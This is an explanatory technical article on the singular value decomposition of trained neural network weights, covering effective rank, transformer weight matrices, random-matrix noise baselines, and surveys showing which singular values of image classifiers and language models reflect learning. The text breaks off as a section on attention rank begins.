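# Singular values and singular vectors of trained weight matrices

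## The decomposition and the matrices it is applied to

A trained neural network consists largely of weight matrices, rectangular tables of numbers that multiply the vectors passing through the network. Training adjusts these numbers, so they must contain whatever the network has learned. But a large language model has hundreds of these matrices, many with millions of entries, and a reader can learn almost nothing from a single entry. The singular value decomposition (SVD), the usual way to take a matrix apart in linear algebra, expresses it as a sum of simple pieces, each with an input direction, an output direction and a number for its strength. Researchers have used these directions and strengths to ask which parts of a matrix differ from random noise, whether single directions have a recognisable meaning, how much of a matrix a network can do without, and whether the list of strengths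 indicates how well a layer was trained. Much of this work needs only the weights, without training data and often without running the network.

### A matrix as a sum of pieces

Let W be a matrix that acts on a column vector x and returns Wx. The SVD writes it as

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + … + σᵣuᵣvᵣᵀ

The vectors v₁, v₂ and so on have length one and are perpendicular to each other, as are the u's. The numbers σᵢ are positive and listed from largest to smallest. Each term is a matrix of rank one. It takes the dot product of x with vᵢ, multiplies it by σᵢ, and scales uᵢ by the result, so its output always lies along a single line. The vᵢ are the right singular vectors, or input directions; the uᵢ are the left singular vectors, or output directions; and the σᵢ are the singular values, whose full list is the spectrum. (Some authors use "spectrum" for the squares σᵢ², which are the eigenvalues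 of WᵀW.) *Six (and a half) intuitions for SVD*, a tutorial post aimed at interpretability work, compares each term to a neuron that detects one direction and outputs another. The comparison is imperfect because a neuron also applies a nonlinear function, and the directions of different neurons need not be perpendicular.

A 2 by 2 case is small enough to do by hand. Take the matrix W with rows (3, 0) and (4, 5). Then WᵀW has rows (25, 20) and (20, 25). Its eigenvectors are (1, 1) and (1, −1), with eigenvalues 45 and 5, so the singular values are √45 ≈ 6.71 and √5 ≈ 2.24. The input directions are those two eigenvectors, each divided by √2 to give it length one. For the output directions, apply W: it sends (1, 1) to (3, 9), which lies along (1, 3), and it sends (1, −1) to (3, −1). These outputs are again at right angles. Multiplying everything out gives the two pieces:

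- the first, of strength 6.71, has rows (1.5, 1.5) and (4.5, 4.5);
- the second, of strength 2.24, has rows (1.5, −1.5) and (−0.5, 0.5).

The two pieces add up to W. An input along (1, 1) passes entirely through the first, an input along (1, −1) passes entirely through the second, and any other input splits between them.

The decomposition is nearly unique. Flipping the signs of uᵢ and vᵢ together leaves the matrix unchanged, so the sign of a singular vector is arbitrary. When two singular values are equal or very close, their individual singular vectors become unstable.

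### Keeping only the largest pieces

Dropping the second piece of the example leaves errors of 1.5, −1.5, −0.5 and 0.5 in the four entries. The squares of these errors sum to 5, which is the square of the dropped singular value. The squares of all the entries of W sum to 50, so the first piece accounts for 90% of the total.

No rank-one matrix is closer to W than its largest piece. More generally, by the Eckart–Young theorem, the sum of the k largest pieces approximates W with the smallest total squared error over the entries that any rank-k matrix can achieve. It also has the smallest worst-case error on inputs of length one, which is σₖ₊₁, the first singular value left out. No rank-k matrix can have a smaller worst-case error, because it must send some unit vector in the span of v₁ to vₖ₊₁ to zero, since that span has k + 1 dimensions. W maps that vector to one of length at least σₖ₊₁,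 so the error there is at least σₖ₊₁.

Engineers use this rank truncation to shrink models. Storing an m by n matrix takes mn numbers, while storing r pieces as two thin factors takes r(m + n). For a 4,096 by 1,024 matrix, which can have rank up to 1,024, the factors take less space only when r is below 820.

The approximation is "best" only in the sense that the theorem counts errors in every entry equally, which amounts to assuming that inputs arrive equally from all directions. In a working network they do not, so a piece with a small singular value may still matter a great deal if the layer's inputs often lie along its input direction. Andriianov, Veprikov and Beznosikov (2026) point out in *Spectral Weight Decay* that compression methods such as SVD-LLM therefore use statistics of the layer's actual inputs.

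### Effective rank

The rank of a matrix is the number of its nonzero singular values. This count is nearly useless for trained weights because, as Martin and Mahoney (2018) found in *Implicit Self-Regularization in Deep Neural Networks*, the matrices of well-trained networks keep full rank in nearly every case, even as their magnitude becomes concentrated in fewer directions. Researchers instead use an effective rank, which estimates how many singular values account for most of the matrix's magnitude and need not be a whole number. Two formulas are common, and they can give very different results.

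Roy and Vetterli, in *The Effective Rank*, a signal-processing paper of 2007, start by turning the singular values into shares, pᵢ = σᵢ / (σ₁ + σ₂ + …). The effective rank is then the exponential of the Shannon entropy of those shares:

erank(W) = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

This measure equals 1 if the matrix has only one nonzero singular value, and it equals the ordinary rank if all the nonzero singular values are the same. Multiplying the matrix by a nonzero constant does not change it, so we can use it to compare layers whose weights differ in overall size.

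The other formula, the stable rank, divides the sum of the squared singular values by the largest square:

srank(W) = (σ₁² + σ₂² + …) / σ₁²

If a matrix has singular values 4, 2, 1 and 1, their shares of the sum are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. The entropy is 1.75 × ln 2, so the effective rank is 2 to the power 1.75, or about 3.36. The stable rank is (16 + 4 + 1 + 1)/16, or 1.375. Entropy can also be computed from the squared singular values, as in Martin and Mahoney's work, and its exponential here is then about 2.28.

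The stable rank never exceeds the entropy-based rank, as *ER-LoRA* (2025), a paper on adapting vision models, also notes, and it can be much lower. A matrix with one singular value of 10 and a hundred of 1 has a stable rank of 2 and an entropy-based rank of about 89. A figure for "effective rank" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which formula was used. The stable rank is more useful for measuring how much the leading direction dominates, and the entropy-based rank for taking the hundred smaller ones into account. *Representations Have Trajectories* (2026), which applies both formulas to activations, reports both for this reason. Andriianov and colleagues chose the entropy formula because a small language model kept its quality when they truncated its matrices to that rank, but quality fell sharply below it. The stable rank did not correspond to any such threshold. However, they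 had trained the model with a penalty that pushes small singular values towards zero, so an ordinary model may not show as sharp a threshold.

### The matrices of a transformer

Most of the networks discussed here are transformers, the architecture behind almost all current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and carries one running vector for each token position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this vector the residual stream. Every layer reads from the stream through a linear map, computes a result, and adds it back to the stream, which does no processing itself.

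The residual stream also has no preferred axes. If one rotates the whole space and every matrix that reads from it or writes to it to match, the model's behaviour is identical. The singular values don't change under such a rotation, and the singular vectors rotate with the space, which is a good part of the SVD's appeal here.

The table gives the sizes for GPT-2 medium, a language model from OpenAI with 24 layers and a residual stream of 1,024 dimensions. Many studies of singular vectors use it or another size of GPT-2.

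| Matrix | Rows × columns | Most nonzero singular values | Right singular vectors lie in | Left singular vectors lie in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OV product (one per head) | 1,024 × 1,024 | 64 | stream at the attended token | stream at the current token |
| QK product (one per head) | 1,024 × 1,024 | 64 | stream at the attended token | stream at the current token |
| MLP input | 4,096 × 1,024 | 1,024 | residual stream | neurons |
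| MLP output | 1,024 × 4,096 | 1,024 | neurons | residual stream |
| Embedding | 1,024 × 50,257 | 1,024 | vocabulary | residual stream |
| Unembedding | 50,257 × 1,024 | 1,024 | residual stream | vocabulary |

Attention heads move information between tokens. A head's value matrix reduces the stream vector at the attended token to 64 numbers, and its output matrix expands those numbers into a vector that is added to the stream at the current token. No nonlinear step comes between the two matrices, so they can be multiplied together. Their product, the OV matrix, determines what the head writes for whatever it attends to. Because everything passes through 64 numbers, the architecture limits the OV matrix to at most 64 nonzero singular values, and the other 960 are exactly zero regardless of training. Researchers prefer to analyse the product because the two factors are partly arbitrary. Inserting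 any invertible 64 by 64 matrix and its inverse between them can change the singular values of both factors without changing what the head does.

Where the head attends depends on a second product, the QK matrix, made from its query and key matrices. Before normalisation, the attention score between a current token with stream vector x and an earlier token with stream vector y is, up to a constant, xᵀW_QK y. The singular value decomposition splits this score into a sum of pieces σᵢ(uᵢ·x)(vᵢ·y). Both singular vectors in a piece are therefore directions the head reads, uᵢ at the current token and vᵢ at the earlier one, and neither is a direction it writes. The score is large when x has a large component along uᵢ and y has a large component along vᵢ. In newer models that encode position by rotating the queries and keys, the product also changes with the distance between the tokens, so no single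 QK matrix describes the head.

The other half of each layer is a feed-forward network, or MLP. Its input matrix maps the residual stream to 4,096 neurons, a nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, and the output matrix maps the neurons back to the stream. Because of the nonlinearity, the two matrices can't be merged, so researchers decompose them one at a time. Only the input matrix's right singular vectors and the output matrix's left singular vectors are directions in the stream. The rank of these matrices isn't limited by a small head dimension, so each can have up to 1,024 nonzero singular values.

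Differences in convention can make comparisons between studies misleading. Transformers normalise the stream before each read, and Elhage and colleagues show that everything in this step except a rescaling can be folded into the adjacent weight matrix, which changes that matrix's singular values. Biases, the constants that a layer adds, can be folded in too. *Beyond Components* (Ahmad, Joshi and Modi, 2025) appends a constant 1 to the input, adds the biases to the matrix as an extra row, and decomposes the enlarged matrix. It also writes vectors as rows, which swaps "left" and "right", so the left singular vectors are the ones that read.

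### From a direction to a list of words

The embedding matrix turns each token into its first stream vector. The unembedding matrix turns the final stream vector into one score for every token in the vocabulary, and a higher score makes a token more likely to come next. A researcher can also multiply another vector of the same length by the unembedding, such as the output direction of an OV piece, then sort the 50,257 scores and read off the top ten or twenty tokens.

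An invented vocabulary of four tokens has unembedding rows (1, 2) for "rain", (0, 2) for "snow", (2, 0) for "desk" and (1, −1) for "tax". The output direction (1, 3)/√10 from the earlier example gives them scores of 2.21, 1.90, 0.63 and −0.63, so it promotes weather words. Since the sign of a singular vector is arbitrary, the lowest-scoring tokens are worth checking too.

The list describes only the direct path from the direction to the output. For the last layer, that path accounts for nearly all of the direction's effect, but later layers may transform or delete what an early layer writes. Directions that a matrix reads need even more care, because a direction can matter to a layer's computation without favouring any next token. The method also returns a ranked list for every vector, including random ones.

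### Inputs, features and kinds of evidence

The activation covariance of a layer is the matrix C that describes how much the layer's inputs vary around their average in each direction. Piece i of the weight matrix contributes σᵢ²vᵢᵀCvᵢ to the variance of the layer's output, so even a piece with a large singular value adds little variance if the inputs hardly vary along vᵢ.

In superposition, a network stores more features (properties of the text) than a space has dimensions, using directions that are not all orthogonal. An SVD cannot list these features one by one, because it returns only orthogonal directions, and at most as many as the matrix's smaller dimension.

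The evidence about trained matrices comes from several kinds of study. Theory predicts the spectrum of pure noise, and surveys of trained networks measure how far real weights depart from it. This locates structure but doesn't explain its function. Labelling studies test whether a direction looks meaningful to a reader, and interventions test whether the network depends on pieces of a matrix by removing or altering them. Training runs show when these pieces form, and comparisons of models before and after fine-tuning show what later training changes. Correlations across many models can show whether the shape of a spectrum is associated with model quality, while engineering trials test whether acting on that shape improves anything. Constructed cases, in which the matrix's contents are known in advance, can prove that a method can mislead, but not how often it does.

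## Theory: the spectrum of noise and of noise plus a signal

Before training, a weight matrix usually contains random numbers drawn independently from one distribution. Like any other matrix, it has an SVD, with a largest and a smallest singular value. Training changes the numbers but does not necessarily erase their randomness. To show that a singular value or vector reflects learning, a researcher therefore has to show that chance alone would be unlikely to produce it.

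Random matrix theory, a branch of probability, describes what a purely random matrix would look like, which gives a baseline for trained weight matrices. In *Random matrix analysis of deep neural network weight matrices*, Thamm, Staats and Rosenow (2022) call this baseline a zero-information hypothesis and take departures from it as signs of information about the task.

### The Marchenko–Pastur law

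Let X be a matrix with N rows and M columns, where N is at least M, and let its entries be independent with mean zero and standard deviation s. Give it a fixed input of length one. Each of the N outputs is then a random number with standard deviation s, so the output vector has length close to s√N. Someone who picks the input after seeing the matrix can get a longer or a shorter output, and with M dimensions to search, the gain or loss is about s√M. In the limit of large matrices this rough argument gives the right answer, and the singular values lie between

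s(√N − √M) and s(√N + √M)

These are the edges of the Marchenko–Pastur law, which also gives the density between them. Write β for M/N and x for a singular value divided by s√N. The density, in the form that Gavish and Donoho (2014), in *Optimal Shrinkage of Singular Values*, use, is then

f(x) = √(4β − (x² − 1 − β)²) / (πβx)

An MLP input matrix in GPT-2 medium has N = 4,096 and M = 1,024. For a pure noise matrix of that shape with s = 0.02, the edges are 0.02 × (64 − 32) = 0.64 and 0.02 × (64 + 32) = 1.92, so noise alone makes the largest singular value three times the smallest. A plot of the values in descending order slopes down smoothly and could easily be mistaken for a ranking by importance. In a square matrix the lower edge is zero, so a tiny singular value doesn't show that training has suppressed a direction.

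### Adding one signal

Now let W = X + t·abᵀ, where a and b are unit vectors with 4,096 and 1,024 entries, chosen independently of X. This is a crude model of a trained layer, in which X is the random starting weights and t·abᵀ is one learned component of strength t that maps the input direction b to the output direction a.

Suppose t is 1.5. If a and b are spread evenly over their entries, the signal changes each weight by about 0.0007, which is 27 times smaller than the standard deviation of the noise. The signal makes up 0.13% of the sum of squared entries. It is too small to find in individual weights, but an SVD can find it because the noise is spread over 1,024 components and the signal is in one.

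Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi (2011), in *The singular values and vectors of low rank perturbations*, proved what happens as such a matrix grows. The outcome depends on whether t exceeds a threshold:

s(NM)^(1/4)

Here the threshold is about 0.905. Below it, the largest singular value of W stays at the noise edge, and in the limit its singular vectors have no overlap with a and b. Above it, one singular value leaves the bulk and settles at

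√((t² + s²N)(t² + s²M)) / t

Their results for the singular vectors, rewritten in the same symbols, are

(v₁·b)² = (t⁴ − s⁴NM) / (t²(t² + s²M))

(u₁·a)² = (t⁴ − s⁴NM) / (t²(t² + s²N))

The left-hand sides are squared overlaps, equal to 1 for a perfect match and 0 for perpendicular vectors. Both reach zero exactly at the threshold. For t = 1.5 we have t² = 2.25, s²N = 1.638 and s²M = 0.410, so the outlier is at √(3.888 × 2.660)/1.5 = 2.14. The squared overlaps are 4.391/5.984 = 0.73 for the input direction, on the short side of the matrix, and 4.391/8.749 = 0.50 for the output direction, on the long side.

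| Planted strength t | Largest singular value | Squared overlap, short side | Squared overlap, long side |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.92 (the noise edge) | 0 | 0 |
| 1.0 | 1.93 | 0.23 | 0.12 |
| 1.5 | 2.14 | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| 2.0 | 2.49 | 0.87 | 0.68 |
| 4.0 | 4.25 | 0.97 | 0.90 |

The outlier is larger than the signal because the noise adds to it. Applying W to b gives 1.5a plus a noise vector of length about 1.28, roughly at right angles to a, so the output has length 1.97. Tilting the input slightly towards directions that the noise happens to amplify raises this length to 2.14, and this tilted input is the top right singular vector. Applying Wᵀ to a gives 1.5b plus noise of length only 0.64. The short-side singular vector is more accurate because it has fewer entries for noise to affect.

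A trained weight matrix can contain a learned signal even when its spectrum has no outliers, because weak signals stay hidden in the bulk. For example, a signal of strength 0.8 exceeds the smallest noise singular values but produces no outlier. A researcher who already knew a and b could still detect it by computing aᵀWb, which would give 0.8 with a standard error of 0.02. The layer can also use the signal if its inputs vary mostly along b.

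Even the singular vectors of an outlier are partly noise. At t = 1.5, the input direction is 31 degrees away from b and the output direction is 45 degrees away from a, so any label for them describes a mixture of signal and noise. The error shrinks slowly as t grows. At t = 4, where the singular value is more than twice the noise edge, a tenth of the long-side vector's squared length still comes from noise.

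If there are several signals with different strengths, each outlier singular vector overlaps only with its own planted vector in the limit. If two strengths are equal, the theorem guarantees only that the observed vectors overlap with the plane spanned by the two planted vectors, and each observed vector can mix the two in any proportion. The planted vectors are also orthogonal to each other by construction, unlike features in superposition.

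### Correcting an outlier for noise

The formula for the outlier's position can be run backwards. If y is the observed singular value divided by s√N, Gavish and Donoho's version gives the planted strength as

t = s√N × √(y² − β − 1 + √((y² − β − 1)² − 4β)) / √2

This correction turns 2.14 back into 1.5. Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2022) proposed the same correction for trained networks in *Boundary between noise and information applied to filtering neural network weight matrices*, but their printed formula lacks the division by √2. As printed, it would return 2.12 here and would enlarge very strong signals instead of shrinking them.

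Restoring the true strength still does not give the best estimate of the planted matrix, because the vectors are wrong too. Keeping the piece u₁v₁ᵀ at its observed strength of 2.14 leaves a total squared error of 2.94, while deleting it leaves t², or 2.25. The smallest error is 1.42, at a strength of 0.91. *The Optimal Hard Threshold for Singular Values is 4/sqrt(3)* (Gavish and Donoho, 2013) shows that a rule restricted to keeping or deleting pieces should therefore set its cut-off well above the noise edge. For a matrix of this shape the cut-off is 1.758·s√N, or 2.25 in the example, so the rule would delete the outlier at 2.14. (The 4/√3 in the title is the corresponding factor for square matrices.) A piece can thus contain a real signal and still be too noisy to keep at its observed strength. However, a trained network may have adapted its other layers to the random part of this one, in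 which case removing the noise could do harm that squared error over the entries does not measure.

### Fluctuations at the edge

The noise edge is exact only for infinitely large matrices. In a finite matrix, the largest noise singular value lands a little above or below the edge, and the Tracy–Widom law describes how it varies. *Implicit Self-Regularization in Deep Neural Networks* gives a formula in which the scale of these fluctuations, for squared singular values, is proportional to M^(−2/3). In the example, this comes to about 0.004 for the largest singular value itself. The outlier at 2.14 is about sixty times that far above the edge, so it needs no formal test. A signal of strength 1.0 is harder to distinguish from noise, because its expected position is only 0.008 above the edge and the largest singular value of a pure noise matrix could land there too.

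For such borderline cases the test requires a very accurate value of s. An error of 1% in s moves the edge by 0.019, about five times the Tracy–Widom scale, which is enough to create or hide an outlier. Another difficulty, noted in *Implicit Self-Regularization in Deep Neural Networks*, is that researchers normally have only one copy of each trained matrix, while the Tracy–Widom law describes a distribution over many. One copy is enough to test whether its largest value would be surprising under the law, but checking the shape of the distribution would take many training runs.

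### Spacings between neighbouring singular values

Another test uses the gaps between consecutive singular values inside the bulk. Small gaps would be common if the values were scattered independently, but they are rare in a random matrix, a property physicists call level repulsion. Martin and Hinrichs (2025), in *SETOL*, trace this line of work to Eugene Wigner, who introduced random matrices to model the energy levels of heavy atomic nuclei.

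The bulk is denser in some places than in others, so the first step is to rescale the values until the average gap is 1 everywhere ("unfolding"). For a real random matrix the gaps d then closely follow the Wigner surmise:

P(d) = (πd/2) exp(−πd²/4)

Under this formula, only 0.8% of gaps are shorter than a tenth of the average, compared with 9.5% for independently scattered values, where the density is exp(−d). A related statistic, the number variance, measures order over longer stretches. It is the variance of the number of values in a window of fixed length. For a window that contains ten values on average, the number variance is 10 under independent scattering and about 0.9 under the random-matrix formula.

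These tests are useful because they don't require s. The shape of the bulk depends on the noise level and the proportions of the matrix, but after unfolding, the gaps follow the same law for a wide class of random matrices. The tests can also detect structure that is easy to miss when looking at the entries. Thamm and colleagues generated diagonal matrices with independent Gaussian numbers on the diagonal, and the gaps followed the exponential law because the diagonal values don't affect one another.

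Agreement with the Wigner surmise is weak evidence that a matrix is random, though. One strong planted signal moves one singular value out of the bulk and leaves the statistics of the other 1,023 almost unchanged. Spacings also depend only on the singular values, so a matrix with the singular values of a random matrix and any orthogonal input and output directions, however meaningful, would agree with the surmise just as well as the random one.

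### The entries of singular vectors

The Porter–Thomas test examines the vectors instead. A singular vector of a large random matrix points in no special direction, so if it has m entries and length one, its entries look like draws from a Gaussian with mean zero and standard deviation 1/√m. On the short side of the example, the standard deviation is 1/32, or about 0.031. The entries are usually compared with the Gaussian using a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which finds the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. The test then converts the gap into a p-value, the probability that a random vector would show a gap at least as large.

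Standard tables for this conversion assume independent entries, but the entries of a unit vector are not quite independent because their squares must sum to 1. Staats and colleagues found that this changes the distribution of gaps substantially. They drew 50,000 random unit vectors, measured the gap for each, and used those gaps as the reference. With this correction, random vectors have an average p-value of 0.5. Individual p-values scatter widely, so the researchers averaged them over 15 neighbouring vectors before looking for a trend along the spectrum.

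Learned vectors also alter the results for the remaining vectors. In a simulation, Staats and colleagues added a rank-ten matrix, built from entries with a slightly negative mean, to a random 1,024 by 512 matrix. The average p-value rose to 0.71. The ten strong components had captured the direction in which all entries are equal, so the other vectors, which are orthogonal to them, had entries that averaged closer to zero than chance would allow. Very high p-values in the bulk can therefore result from structure elsewhere in the matrix.

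Thamm and colleagues also use the inverse participation ratio, the sum of the fourth powers of a unit vector's entries. For a vector with m entries, it equals 1 if only one entry is nonzero, 1/m if all entries have the same size, and close to 3/m if the vector is a normalized Gaussian vector. It is most useful for finding vectors concentrated on a few coordinates.

Both measures depend on the coordinate axes, which limits what they can detect in a transformer. On the neuron side, each axis is a neuron, so a learned vector may well be concentrated in a few entries. The residual stream has no preferred axes, so a learned direction there can have perfectly Gaussian entries. If a and b in the example are randomly oriented, the outlier at 2.14 will pass the Porter–Thomas test even though its singular value distinguishes it from noise.

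### Assumptions, and the meaning of a rejection

The formulas above assume a large matrix. The baseline also assumes that the entries are independent and share a common variance, and calculating its edges requires knowing s. The size assumption is the easiest to satisfy. In Gavish and Donoho's simulation, even a 100 by 100 matrix with two planted signals has outliers close to where the theory predicts.

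The noise level s is harder to get, because it isn't known for a trained matrix. Estimating it from all the entries counts the signals as noise. In the example, ten planted pieces of strength 10 would raise the estimate by 26% and move the apparent edge from 1.92 to 2.43, above the outlier at 2.14. Gavish and Donoho instead estimate s from the median singular value, which a few strong signals barely change. For pure noise of this shape and level the median is about 1.23, so an observed median converts directly into an estimate of s. Thamm and colleagues fit the Marchenko–Pastur curve to the bulk, with the upper edge and the variance as separate free parameters. This fits trained spectra better, but the extra freedom also makes a good fit weaker evidence that the bulk is noise.

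Independence fails in some ordinary situations that involve no learning. Adding 0.001 to every weight in the example, a twentieth of the standard deviation, is equivalent to adding a signal of strength 2.05 and produces an outlier near 2.53. Unequal variances also raise the largest singular value, to at least 2.96 if a tenth of the columns have twice the standard deviation of the rest. Folding a normalisation step into the weights can create such differences between columns. Very heavy-tailed entries, without the finite fourth moment that Gavish and Donoho require, can produce large singular values even when they are independent, which matters for claims about power-law tails. The Marchenko–Pastur law does not describe OV and QK products, because the entries of a product of two random matrices are not independent.

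The threshold also depends on the starting weights. Some networks begin with random orthogonal matrices, whose singular values all equal 1. Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi show that when such a matrix is square, a signal of any positive strength produces an outlier. Their theory assumes that the signal is independent of the noise. Training violates this assumption because the gradients that produce the learned part depend on the weights already present.

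A rejection shows that the matrix is unlikely to have come from the assumed noise model. Something other than learning may have caused the deviation, and the network may not use the part of the matrix that deviates.

A failure to reject proves even less, because learned weights can look random. Thamm and colleagues describe a student network that learns to copy a teacher with the same architecture and random weights. If the student copies the teacher perfectly, all of its weights are learned, but no test in this section would detect that. Small changes can also go undetected, because the random starting weights dominate the statistics. When the starting weights are available, Thamm and colleagues suggest subtracting them and analysing the difference. In networks whose weights had barely changed during training, this revealed a low-rank part that was not visible in the full matrices.

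## Surveys of trained networks against the noise baseline

In 2022, Thamm and colleagues ran these tests on six kinds of image classifier. They trained three small networks on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes. Two were fully connected with three hidden layers, and the third was convolutional, which means it slides small learned filters across the image. The other three, AlexNet, VGG16 and VGG19, were large convolutional networks that others had trained on ImageNet, a much bigger collection. The small networks all classified their training images perfectly, but the fully connected ones classified only about 55% of new images correctly, compared with 78.5% for the convolutional one.

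### Largely random spectra in image classifiers

The gaps between singular values showed no sign of learning. The researchers tested 22 weight matrices, including those from three training runs of one network, and none had gaps that differed from the Wigner surmise at the 5% level (the lowest p-value was 0.16). They also fitted a more general formula whose parameter is 1 for the Wigner surmise and 0 for independently scattered values, and their estimates of the parameter ranged from 0.79 to 1.04. Over longer stretches of the spectrum, the number variance grew with the logarithm of the window length, as it does in a random matrix.

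A few strong outliers can't be detected from the gaps between singular values, so the other tests matter more here. In one fully connected network, the bulk of the singular values was distributed much as it was before training, but some values were larger than any in the initial matrix. Most singular vectors passed the Porter–Thomas test. In the fully connected networks, AlexNet, and VGG19, the p-values dropped only for vectors with large singular values. Thamm and colleagues concluded that most of a trained matrix holds no relevant information and that learning may be concentrated only in the largest singular values. They doubted that those values generally follow a power law.

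Two of their results do not fit this conclusion. In a convolutional layer of the small network, vectors at both ends of the spectrum failed the test. The researchers gave this little weight because the matrix had only 300 singular values. The other result came from an experiment that controlled how far the weights moved during training. Where the weights moved furthest (the "rich" regime), vectors with the smallest singular values failed as well.

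At the opposite extreme, the "lazy" regime, the weights barely moved and the second hidden layer looked random throughout. The network still classified 50.4% of new images correctly, compared with 55.2% under ordinary training. When Thamm and colleagues reset that layer to its starting weights, accuracy fell to 42.3%. Training had therefore changed the layer in a way that added about eight percentage points of accuracy, but none of the tests on the full matrix detected the change.

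### Departures at both ends in language models

In *Small Singular Values Matter*, Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2024) extended the survey to three transformers: BERT, an early language model from Google with a 768-dimensional residual stream; Pythia-410m, a small research model; and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. They decomposed the query, key, value and attention-output matrices separately instead of forming QK and OV products, so the Marchenko–Pastur law is a suitable baseline.

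In all three models, the query matrices departed from the noise baseline more than the attention-output matrices did. The table shows where departures appeared in block 10 (one transformer layer) of the two newer models.

| Matrix | Pythia-410m | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Query | large values | large values |
| Key | large values | large and small values |
| Value | large values | large and small values |
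| Attention output | none of note | none of note |
| MLP input | large and small values | large and small values |
| MLP output | large and small values | no small outliers |

BERT was broadly similar. Its MLP input matrices departed from the baseline at both ends of the singular value spectrum, and its query and key matrices had strong outliers, but its value matrices stayed closer to the baseline.

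Matrix shape explains part of this pattern. Unlike Llama's, Pythia's key and value matrices are square, so their lower noise edge is zero and they could not show small outliers.

The contrast between value and attention-output matrices is weak evidence about function, because the way an OV matrix splits into these two factors is partly arbitrary. Staats and colleagues take the attention-output matrices' small deviation from the noise baseline as a sign of limited learning. That may be true of the attention-output matrix without being true of the whole head.

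### How a small singular value can reflect learning

The outliers among the smallest singular values were unexpected and need a different explanation from the large ones. In the signal-plus-noise model, a few planted signals that are independent of the noise can push singular values above the upper edge but never below the lower one. A singular value can fall below the lower edge only if the learned part of the matrix partly cancels the random weights.

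The noise matrix X from the earlier example has a smallest singular value of about 0.64 and sends a typical unit vector b to an output of length about 1.28. If training cancels three quarters of that output, so that W = X − 0.75·(Xb)bᵀ, then W sends b to a vector of length about 0.32, and its smallest singular value can be no larger than that. If training cancelled all of the output, b would be the last right singular vector, with a singular value of zero. Training that suppresses a layer's response to a direction can therefore move that direction to the bottom of the layer's spectrum.

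Some small outliers could instead come from how the researchers set the baseline. They estimated the noise level from all the entries of each matrix, because regularisation (a penalty on large weights) had shrunk some of Llama's matrices. Strong signals inflate this estimate. The 26% error from the earlier example would raise the lower edge from 0.64 to 0.81, and about a tenth of the ordinary noise values would then fall below it.

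The singular vectors provide a check that does not depend on the noise level. Staats and colleagues ran text through each model and computed the covariance of each layer's input activations. For each right singular vector, they recorded the largest dot product, or overlap, with any eigenvector of that covariance. A random direction in BERT's 768 dimensions would reach about 0.12. In the MLP input matrix of BERT's block 10, vectors at both ends of the spectrum exceeded 0.5, while overlap was much lower inside the noise range. Elsewhere, overlap was also high where the spectrum departed from the baseline, and it was negligible in the attention-output matrices.

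This makes it hard to dismiss the small outliers as an artefact. It also fits how training works, because each gradient update to a matrix is a sum of products of an error vector and an input vector, and so can only change the matrix's response to directions that the inputs occupy. The overlap is therefore good evidence of where the data shaped the weights, but not of what the resulting directions do. It is also computed without the eigenvalues, so a singular vector scores equally well whether it matches a direction in which the inputs vary greatly or one in which they hardly vary.

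In Pythia checkpoints, the directions with large singular values in block 10 already overlapped with the covariance in every type of matrix after 1,000 updates. The directions with small singular values began to overlap later, in the MLP matrices. The attention-output matrix gained some overlap early and then lost it, so training changed this matrix even though it resembled noise at the end.

### Removing groups of singular values

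Staats and colleagues tested whether the models use these parts of the spectrum by setting singular values to zero. Removing a single value had a negligible effect, so they divided each spectrum into ten equal groups and removed one group at a time.

They first fine-tuned BERT on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, and reached an average accuracy of 73.6% over five runs. Then they removed one tenth of the singular values, grouped by size, from all matrices of a single type. For every type, accuracy fell most when they removed the largest tenth, as expected, because this alters the matrix most. Removing the smallest tenth is a better test because it alters the matrix least. In the MLP input matrices, this still caused a large drop in accuracy, and the small-value vectors of these matrices had also failed the Porter–Thomas test most clearly.

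The small-value vectors of the key matrices also failed the test, but removing them had no significant effect on BoolQ. It did reduce performance on WiC, a task that asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. A departure from noise can thus reflect something learned in pre-training that a particular task doesn't need.

The result also holds for ordinary text prediction. The 2025 conference version of *Small Singular Values Matter* reports perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting text. Deleting the singular values outside the noise range raised perplexity far more than deleting values from the bulk.

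Removing larger portions of the bulk also degraded BERT considerably. Staats and colleagues attribute this to later layers that have adapted to the random part of a matrix, so singular values that look like noise can be necessary even when they carry no trace of the data. They tested this explanation on fully connected image classifiers, one trained normally to 53% accuracy and one in the lazy regime to 44%. Matrices that had learned robust features tolerated the deletions well, while nearly random ones did not.

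In another experiment, the researchers removed the smallest tenth of the singular values from nearly all of BERT's matrices, either before or after fine-tuning. Removing them before fine-tuning left the final accuracy within the variation between runs, but removing them afterwards lowered it significantly. The researchers infer that fine-tuning works mainly through the small singular values. They offer this as the reason selective rank reduction, which deletes small singular values, had helped models not fine-tuned for the task. They also speculate, without testing it, that such pruning could undo a model's alignment training.

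This inference is less secure than the others, because only a model that loses part of its weights before fine-tuning gets further training that could repair the damage. The result would look much the same if the smallest singular values had mattered all along and fine-tuning could replace them. Briefly retraining the models that lost weights after fine-tuning would help to separate the two explanations.

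### Why the two surveys disagree

Thamm and colleagues found learned information in only the largest singular values, but two years later the same three researchers found it in both the largest and the smallest. The method explains part of the difference. Thamm and colleagues set the lower edge of their fitted Marchenko–Pastur curve equal to the smallest singular value they observed, so they could not have detected an outlier below the bulk. Many of their matrices were also square, which rules out such outliers. Learning at the small end could have shown up only in the singular vectors, and it did in two cases.

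The method cannot explain all the differences in results. The first dense layers of AlexNet and VGG19 are far from square, and their small-value vectors passed the same Porter–Thomas test that BERT's MLP input vectors failed. The networks differ in architecture, data and training, and no experiment has varied these one at a time. The rich-regime result suggests that small-value vectors may depart from randomness when training moves the weights a long way. On present evidence, the 2022 conclusion describes some image classifiers well but does not extend to transformers.

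### The rank of attention, in weights and in use

Query matrices departed strongly from noise in all three language models, which might suggest that a few directions dominate an attention head's queries. Lee (2026), in *Compressible Softmax-Attended Language under Incompressible Attention*, measured this for the heads of five models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. (The abstract gives 5,888 heads, but the listed models have 2,928 in total.) Lee defines effective rank as the number of singular components needed to reach 90% of the sum of squared singular values, and computes it for two matrices per head.

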